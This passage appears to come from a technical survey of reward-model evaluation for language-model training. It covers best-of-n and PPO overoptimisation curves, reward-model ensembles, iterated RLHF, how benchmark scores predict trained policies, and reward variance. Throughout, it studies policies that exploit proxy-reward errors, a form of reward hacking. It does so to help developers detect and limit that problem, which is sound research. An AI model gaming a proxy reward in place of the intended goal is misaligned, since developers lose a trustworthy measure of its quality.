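Only one of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, had a clear peak followed by a fall. Its share of correct programs was highest at $n=2$ and had dropped 5.9 points by $n=32$ (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). With three others, selection did harm from the start. Best-of-32 was worse than a random choice by 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. The curves weren't needed to reject InternLM2-7B or Nemotron-340B for this task, because Frick and colleagues had already measured their pairwise accuracy at 44% and 49%.

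The researchers then tested a simple remedy. On half of the data, they checked whether the top four responses were worse than average and, if so, chose a maximum $n$. On the other half, they compared the capped selection with best-of-32. The cap raised correctness by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points over all 65. Low pairwise accuracy predicted where a cap would help about as well as the top-four check did (AUC 0.972 versus 0.983, a difference well within the noise), but the top-four check is more directly linked to the values of $n$ at which the fault matters.

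A separate experiment suggests that a fall can come from the way the reward model's input is formatted. Gui and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with a Tülu 3 reward model. When the reward model received the question and the answer, there was no clear fall. When it received only the answer, correctness peaked at $n=4$ and fell 6.0 points by $n=256$. The clear fall disappeared when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual chat format, so the changed format, rather than the missing question, may have caused it. Before attributing a fall to the reward model itself, the tester should check that its input matches the format it was trained on.

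### Mistakes among the best responses

Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the proxy score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $\lambda=0.1$, a response that scores 1 gets about 150 times as much weight as one that scores 0.5. Mistakes among responses that score below 0.5 hardly matter, because the policy now rarely writes them.

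Reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can also perform differently under best-of-n. Suppose two reward models score every response in the better half above every response in the worse half. One ranks the better half correctly and the worse half in reverse, and the other does the opposite. Each orders 75% of pairs correctly. The table shows the average quality percentile of the response that best-of-n keeps with each model.

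| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 50 | 67 | 80 | 89 | 97 |
| Worse half reversed | 50 | 62.5 | 78 | 89 | 97 |
| Better half reversed | 50 | 62.5 | 66 | 61 | 53 |

Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward model that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly gets close to the best possible result at moderate KL distances. They assume that each gold score corresponds to exactly one proxy score, so their analysis leaves out noise.

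The researchers tested the idea on rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt. To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two responses and added criteria that distinguished them. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" ones from 16 leading models. They measured how often each kind of rubric matched GPT-4.1's preferences, and trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on its scores. The win rates below are for medical questions, against a stronger version of the policy.

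| Responses used to refine the rubric | Accuracy on a stronger policy's pairs | Accuracy on the initial policy's pairs | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

Ties counted as errors, so an accuracy below 50% doesn't mean a rubric was worse than guessing. Replacing the good pair with a great one lowered accuracy on the initial policy's pairs but improved the trained policy, as the theory predicts. The bottom two rows fit the theory less well, since the rubric that produced the best policy was slightly less accurate on the stronger policy's pairs. With longer training, win rates for the unrefined and one-pair rubrics peaked early and then dropped quickly. With four great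 and diverse pairs, the drop came much later.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, so some of the improvement could reflect its preferences. Scores on HealthBench, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics, also rose, from 0.300 with the unrefined rubric to 0.351 with the best one. Adding Gemini's responses to the training data of an ordinary reward model raised the policy's win rate from 26.8% to 30.7% but left its HealthBench score unchanged, which suggests that the reward model had learned more about style than about medicine.

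### Ensembles and fresh preferences

Combining several reward models is an older way to delay the fall in gold score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies. In some runs they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people.

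"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tests best-of-n up to $n=12{,}500$, or 8.4 nats, on 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring the responses took about 700 hours of GPU time. Combining five proxies of 44 million parameters each improved the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% when some labels were flipped. Averaging the five proxies' scores still led to overoptimisation with flipped labels. When the scores were combined by taking the minimum or by penalising disagreement, the gold score did not fall with either set of labels.

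Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty on a single proxy worked no better than stopping training early.

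These results look better than those of Eisenstein and colleagues, whose ensembles still rewarded lists and overlong summaries. A likely reason is that Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which doesn't favour any style, whereas human preference data can lead every member of an ensemble to learn the same bias.

Developers can also collect new preferences as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the same gold reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new proxy and ran PPO. In the first round, gold scores collapsed to below their starting level beyond a distance of about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the initial policy, gold scores in the fourth round stayed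 positive even at that distance.

Training each proxy on the preferences from all rounds worked best. This gave later proxies more data, but the fresh responses must also have helped, because training on only the newest 1,000 pairs prevented the collapse too. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round but never closed, and most methods gained little after the third round. Policies whose training started from an overoptimised one rarely recovered.

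Wolf and colleagues also put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and compared their whole distributions. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high KL distances. A tester who checks only whether the two averages agree could miss this part of the problem.

### Reading a curve

If the curve is still rising at the largest $n$ tested, it supports using best-of-n up to that $n$, but not at larger values. This applies only to the prompts and policy tested, and only if the reference doesn't share the reward model's errors.

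To interpret a flat curve, the tester needs to compare it with the ceiling. If the two meet, the reward model is already picking the best responses. If the curve is flat well below the ceiling, the reward model can't distinguish between the remaining candidates, or the curve may be close to its peak. In the example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain is 0.96 at $n=32$ and 0.95 at $n=1{,}000$. The developer should then use the smallest $n$ on the flat part, which takes less compute and leaves less room for errors among the top-scored responses.

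When the curve falls, the tester should first check that the drop is real. An ordinary confidence interval for the drop doesn't account for the peak being the highest of many noisy estimates. Gui and colleagues use intervals that account for the choice of peak. A simpler option is to find the peak on half of the prompts and measure the drop on the other half. If the drop is real, people should read the responses that the reward model picked at the peak and at the largest n.

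The tester should also plot each type of prompt separately. If correctness falls by 17 points on programming and rises by 5 on each of four other subjects, the average still rises slightly.

### Equal KL distance, unequal pressure

Best-of-32 may move the policy about as far as light PPO training does, but that is a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats. Some of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs went past 150 nats, and best-of-n would need more than $10^{65}$ responses per prompt to get that far.

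The same KL distance can also reflect different amounts of selection. If 1 in 20 of the initial policy's responses opens with "Certainly", and training makes every response open that way without changing anything else, the KL distance is $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats. That is more than for best-of-32, yet the responses are no better and needn't score any higher. All of the KL distance in best-of-n comes from selecting for a higher proxy score, while some of the distance in reinforcement learning comes from changes unrelated to the reward.

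Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL distance than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. The reinforcement learning curve also had a different shape, $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$. If the gold score peaks at 4 nats in best-of-n, that therefore doesn't mean a developer should stop PPO at 4 nats.

The proxy score is a better common scale for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the scores and reached a higher peak gold score. A tester can use the proxy score to check whether a pool covers the range that training will reach. If proxy scores are roughly normal, the winner of best-of-32 is on average 2.1 standard deviations above the initial policy's mean.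 If PPO raises the average proxy score by 4 standard deviations, the initial policy produces a response that scores that high only about once in 31,600 attempts. A pool of 32 will almost never contain one, so the tester has to sample a new pool from the trained policy and get reference scores for it.

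## How well held-out scores predict the trained policy

Scoring a pool of responses takes much less compute than training a policy, so developers would like to choose a reward model from its results on the pool alone. To check whether this works, researchers test several reward models on held-out responses, optimise a policy on each, and correlate the test scores with the quality of the policies. The sample size in such a study is the number of reward models, however many prompts the test contains. Apart from one large best-of-n experiment, the studies below used between 6 and 20 reward models.

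### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with flipped labels. Each serves in turn as the gold reward model for the other nine, which gives 90 combinations. All ten started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and learned from the same set of about 105,000 pairs. The flips overlapped, so the labels for a reward model with 10% flipped and one with 15% flipped would differ on only 5% of the training pairs.

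They measured accuracy on the original RewardBench. They then optimised Llama 3 8B Instruct on its 2,733 distinct prompts, once with best-of-1,280 and once with PPO without a KL penalty. To compare the results they used the normalised drop ratio, the share of the possible gain that the proxy achieves. In a form that also covers PPO, it is

$$\frac{J(\text{policy optimised on the proxy})-J(\text{initial policy})}{J(\text{policy optimised on the gold model})-J(\text{initial policy})},$$

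where $J$ is a policy's average gold score. With PPO the ratio can exceed 1, because training on the gold scores doesn't always find the policy that does best on them.

The table shows how well accuracy predicted this ratio.

| | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

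The bottom row gives the reciprocal rank of the policy optimised on the most accurate of the nine proxies, so second place counts as 0.5. Picking a proxy at random would average 0.31. Choosing by accuracy does much better, but with PPO it scores only about 0.5, the same as if the chosen policy finished second every time.

Wen and colleagues think the link is weaker for PPO than for best-of-n because best-of-n is a gentler and more stable way to optimise. To check, they repeated PPO with different KL penalties and found a Spearman correlation of 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10. These results fit their explanation, but the main experiment had found 0.61 without a penalty, using the same reward models. Since the two experiments differed by 0.13 on the same setting, the rise of 0.19 with a penalty isn't strong evidence for the explanation.

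The correlation also depended on the subject of the test prompts. With best-of-n, results on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but at most 0.34 with accuracy on any other category. With PPO this pattern disappeared, and the correlation between accuracy and results on mathematics was only 0.15. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so what the policy learns from one category can change its responses in another.

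Flipping labels at random is a convenient way to make reward models of different quality. But as in the ensemble experiments, it doesn't give them biases like those of public reward models, which differ in their training data and base models. The researchers also tested reward models trained on between a tenth and all of the data. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well for these, perhaps because the models were too alike to rank. It was a better predictor for reward models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on the same data.

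### More responses or more prompts

Most of the correlations above came from one pair of responses per prompt. To test whether a small pool predicts better, Wen and colleagues sampled new responses and compared accuracy on two responses per prompt with accuracy on five. With five, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO.

These gains are smaller than the variation between the 64 sets of responses that the researchers drew for each test, which was about ±0.04 with two responses per prompt. With five, the variation was less than ±0.02. That may be a better reason to use five than the gains are, because a tester usually draws only one set, and more responses per prompt make an unrepresentative set less likely.

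The measure with the highest correlations, 0.677 and 0.688, was $\xi$, a rank correlation introduced by the statistician Sourav Chatterjee. To calculate it, the tester sorts the responses by reference score and adds up the jumps in proxy rank between neighbours:

$$\xi=1-\frac{3\sum_{i=1}^{M-1}|R_{i+1}-R_i|}{M^2-1}.$$

Five responses in perfect order and five in perfectly reversed order both have four jumps of 1 and a $\xi$ of 0.5, so a tester who relied on $\xi$ alone could pick a reward model that prefers the worst responses. Kendall's correlation doesn't have this problem, and it predicted the trained policy almost as well as $\xi$ (0.665 and 0.686). Calibration error was a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

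Scoring five responses per prompt instead of two takes two and a half times as many responses, so the researchers fixed the total number to make the comparison fair. With 1,000 responses, for example, a tester could sample two for each of 500 prompts, giving 500 pairs, or five for each of 200 prompts, giving 2,000 pairs. Using more responses per prompt generally predicted the trained policy better than using more prompts. The advantage shrank as the total grew, and beyond about 5,500 responses, adding more of either made little difference.

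The result changes when people supply the labels, because the labelling effort then depends on the number of comparisons. The researchers simulated a labeller who prefers the response with the higher gold score 88% of the time when the scores differ by 1 and 62% of the time when they differ by 0.25. The labeller sorted each prompt's responses by comparing two at a time. Sorting five responses takes up to seven comparisons, so a budget of 700 comparisons covers 700 prompts with two responses each but about 100 prompts with five. Larger pools of responses per prompt still gave better predictions for best-of-n, though on small budgets the benefit soon faded as the pools grew. They had no clear advantage for PPO.

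When a program or another model provides the reference scores, four or five responses per prompt are a better use of the budget than a single pair on twice as many prompts. With human comparisons, single pairs on many prompts predict the trained policy about as well, at least for PPO. But single pairs can't produce a best-of-n curve, so a developer who needs one has to collect more responses per prompt anyway.

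### RewardBench 2 and two kinds of optimisation

In the largest study of this kind, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose from 16 responses to each prompt. The prompts came from seven existing evaluations of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. The responses came from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example responses but not yet on preferences. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average results of their choices. The benchmark's factuality section was the best predictor overall, and its mathematics section predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well.

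The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. With stronger ones, too many of the 16 responses were correct, so the choice of reward model mattered less. Results on the seven evaluations then no longer correlated even with each other. A developer with a strong policy should therefore expect a correlation below 0.87 unless the prompts are hard enough to leave room for improvement.

They also trained the same policy with PPO on 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations.

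| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, trained on Tülu preferences, some with Skywork's added | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tülu, trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, trained on Skywork preferences only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

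In the top row, RewardBench 2 scores differ by 19 points, but the trained policies' scores differ by only 1.2. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a slightly better policy than the one that scored 68.7 (60.2 versus 59.8). The bottom row shows the three reward models with the highest RewardBench 2 scores. They were also the best at choosing from 16 responses, yet PPO training with them barely improved the policy.

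Correlations calculated from the published figures show how much depends on the three reward models with flipped preferences.

| Correlation of RewardBench 2 score with | All 17 | Without the three |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 result | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| PPO result | 0.72 | −0.72 |

If a study includes a few reward models trained on reversed labels, a benchmark that gives them low scores will show a respectable correlation with policy quality, but developers rarely need a benchmark to rule those models out. Among the 14 reward models they might plausibly consider, higher scores went with worse policies, mostly because of the three built on Llama Instruct.

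Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to lineage. Tülu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model but had different later training, and PPO worked best when the reward model and the policy shared that training too. It also worked better when the reward model was trained on prompts like those used in PPO. The gap remained when they lowered the KL penalty. They didn't establish why lineage matters, and with only three reward models in the group, something else they share could be responsible. These three also rank highest on the original RewardBench, PPE's correctness tests and RM-Bench, so the problem isn't specific to RewardBench 2.

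The results in the top row may be nearly identical partly because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, across several training settings. If one reward model led to early overoptimisation and another didn't, the best checkpoints could still look alike. A developer can choose the best checkpoint this way only with reference scores to judge when to stop training.

The researchers suggest copying the training data and settings of the highest-scoring reward model and using them to train a model from the same lineage as the policy, rather than simply downloading the highest-scoring model.

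### Nine policies judged by people

The studies so far graded policies with a gold model or automatic checks, but Frick and colleagues used human votes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO nine times, each time on a preference set built from a different reward model's scores, and put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena. Over six days, users cast 12,190 votes on anonymous pairs of responses from these policies and a few unmodified Llama models.

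Arena scores work like chess ratings, with a 38-point lead corresponding to a 55% chance of winning a vote. The original policy scored 1178. The best of the nine trained policies, which learned from Athene-RM-70B's choices, scored 1216, and the worst, which learned from Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's, scored 1172. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Five policies scored above the original, and the other four scored below it by less than the margin of error.

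Pairwise accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these scores best, and the researchers report an overall correlation of 0.77 for the benchmark. Judging each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt raised the correlation to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training, so a good average doesn't make up for it. The results had almost no correlation with how well a reward model reproduced people's ranking of 20 language models.

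On the pools of 32 responses with checkable answers, pairwise accuracy and AUC predicted the trained policy's performance better than summaries of the best-of-n curve did, and mathematics was the most informative subject. The policy was trained with DPO, which uses a fixed set of responses and so gives the policy less opportunity to search for responses that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues note that the curves may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation, though they didn't test this.

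Nine reward models are too few to rank the measures reliably. A correlation of 0.77 from nine points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95, and a measure with no predictive value would reach 0.58 by chance one time in 20. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of measure and subject, so the highest correlation is probably inflated.

A test can predict the trained policy's performance poorly if its prompts don't match the training prompts. InternLM2-7B did worse than random selection on PPE's programming pools, but the policy trained on its choices still ranked third of the nine policies. Most of the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena, with some general knowledge and mathematics questions added, so a weakness on short Python exercises had little chance to affect the policy.

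### Benchmarks for a particular use

In a study of cultural knowledge, a benchmark on the same subject predicted the results of reinforcement learning much better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, in which the reward model must pick one good response out of four. They then used GRPO to train a policy on each of 17 reward models, starting from the same Tülu model as in the RewardBench 2 experiments, and tested the policies on other questions about culture. Benchmark scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, equivalent to a correlation of at least 0.77. Scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench, explained less than 10%.

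Their reward models came from various base models, so test scores can still correlate with the performance of trained policies when lineages are mixed. A likely reason for the better result is that the prompts matched the purpose, which is consistent with the best-of-n result in the label-flipping experiment. But GPT-4o graded two of the three final evaluations, and the researchers found that most reward models relied on superficial cues, such as an explicit mention of a culture. If GPT-4o gives higher grades for the same cues, that accounts for part of the correlation.

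The evidence for *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of personal preferences, is much weaker than its description suggests. The benchmark contains 2,830 questions from individual users, with a list of what each user wanted from the answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met these wishes and one that avoided meeting them. Human raters judged both responses good in general, but only the first suited to the user. No reward model chose the first response more than 76% of the time in any of the three subject areas.

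Ma and colleagues checked whether the benchmark predicts results by using six reward models with a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and having a larger Qwen model grade the responses against the users' wishes. The Spearman correlation between benchmark rank and final rank was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. They call the correlation strong, and it is higher than the 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalised test sets. But a random ranking of six reward models would reach 0.26 about one time in three and 0.37 about one time in four.

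They defend the rankings by pointing out that each accuracy comes from about a thousand pairs and has a margin of only about 3 points. This means they measured the six reward models precisely, but the relationship still might not hold for a seventh. The reward models also received no information about the user, so they could match a user's preferences only where those agreed with most people's.

### Accurate scores that barely vary

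Lineage and mismatched prompts aren't the only reasons a highly accurate reward model can produce a disappointing policy. Razin and colleagues argue that such a model can teach very slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy is likely to write. They call the spread of these scores the reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

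where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's responses to that prompt.

Reinforcement learning makes responses more probable if they score above this average and less probable if they score below it. The simplest policy has one adjustable weight per response, and training changes each weight in proportion to

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big[r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big].$$

When all the likely responses score close to the average, the weights hardly move, even if the order is perfect.

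In the following invented example, a policy writes a poor, a fair or a good response with equal probability, so its average gold score is 0.5. Reward model E orders all three pairs correctly, and F gets one wrong. The last column shows the policy's average gold score after one training step, which is the same size for both reward models.

| | Poor | Fair | Good | Average gold score after one step |
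|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Model E | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.503 |
| Model F | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.600 |

The less accurate model improves the policy about 30 times as much. Multiplying all of E's scores by 50 would reverse the result, raising E's figure to 0.660. For this reason, Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing their variance. Rescaling doesn't always help, because a reward model may use most of its range on responses the policy never writes, such as gibberish, and leave little for the responses it does write. GRPO usually divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation. This would correct for the small scale of E's scores, but it also magnifies noise when the scores are nearly equal.

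Razin and colleagues prove that if $V$ is the average reward variance over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold, but high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress. They also prove that a very inaccurate reward model can beat a perfect one, but this proof assumes the simplified policy with one weight per response and exact gradients, which developers never have. None of this affects best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters and E would be the better choice.

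Their main experiment used the five reward models described earlier, which differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy, Pythia-2.8B. They added a sixth by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
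| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers trained the policy for six passes through the prompts. Training on the squeezed gold scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. Training on a proxy also beat training on the ordinary gold scores for the first couple of passes, but with longer training on a proxy, the gold score levelled off sooner and could fall. The policy usually reached the same gold score at a smaller KL distance when the reward model was accurate.

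After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in gold score across the six reward models. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative figures depend heavily on the squeezed model, which was designed to be perfectly accurate but to train the policy slowly. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five ordinary reward models in the same order. Both predict the results equally well by rank, so these five models give no way to tell which of the two made the difference. The experiment establishes that low variance can slow training even when the reward model is perfectly accurate. It is less clear how often this happens with the reward models that developers train.

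In a further experiment with four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, the best reward model varied from one policy to another, and the most accurate wasn't always the best. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every policy, and training with it raised its own scores the most, but it was inaccurate, so the gold score didn't rise to match.

Reward variance is easy to add to a pool test because it needs no reference scores. The tester calculates the variance of the proxy scores for each prompt, then averages across prompts. To compare reward models, the tester must first put their scores on one scale, for example by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation on a shared set of responses from many sources. Low average variance is a reason to try a short training run before trusting a high accuracy.

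### Whether the pool has to come from the policy

Reward variance depends on the policy, so measuring it requires the policy's own responses. It is less settled whether measuring accuracy requires them too. Wen and colleagues calculated accuracy on responses from four language models, including Llama 3 8B, which they later optimised. The table shows the Spearman correlation between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio.

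| Source of the test responses | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (the policy) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| RewardBench's original pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |

The policy's own responses were the worst predictor of best-of-n and the best predictor of PPO. Most of the differences were no larger than the variation between draws (±0.03 to ±0.05). Wen and colleagues conclude that sampling from the policy may be unnecessary.

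The researchers found that the quality of the responses in a pair mattered more than who wrote them. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when measured on pairs of a high-ranked and a middling response. That makes sense if training moves the policy towards better responses, where ranking mistakes do the most damage. For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive on pairs of a middling and a low-ranked response. The researchers explain this by saying that best-of-n optimises less intensely, but the result is still surprising with $n$ as large as 1,280, because best-of-n keeps only the response with the highest proxy score.

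By contrast, Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses tended to raise the policy's proxy scores without a matching rise in its gold scores.

The two groups probably disagree because they built their reward models differently. All ten in the label-flipping study were trained on the same responses, so none had a special weakness on Llama's. Those with more flipped labels were worse on every model's responses, so any reasonable test set would rank the ten in roughly the same order. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the training responses, which creates weaknesses that only the policy's own responses can expose. Public reward models also differ in the collections they were trained on, so this second result is the better guide for a developer choosing among them, and the test pool should come from the policy.

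In PPE, votes on responses from 20 different models predicted the Arena scores better than correctness in pools sampled from a single model. But none of those pools came from the policy that Frick and colleagues trained, and the Arena scores were also based on votes. The comparison is therefore better evidence about matching the labels to the goal than about matching the responses to the policy.

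Scores on responses from the policy to be trained don't always predict the result of training. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, Malik and colleagues sampled the 16 responses from the same Tülu model that they later trained with PPO. The three reward models built on Llama Instruct chose better responses than the other reward models did, but training on them produced some of the worst policies. A developer can therefore use the starting policy's responses to choose two or three reward models, then do a short training run with each and test the resulting policies.
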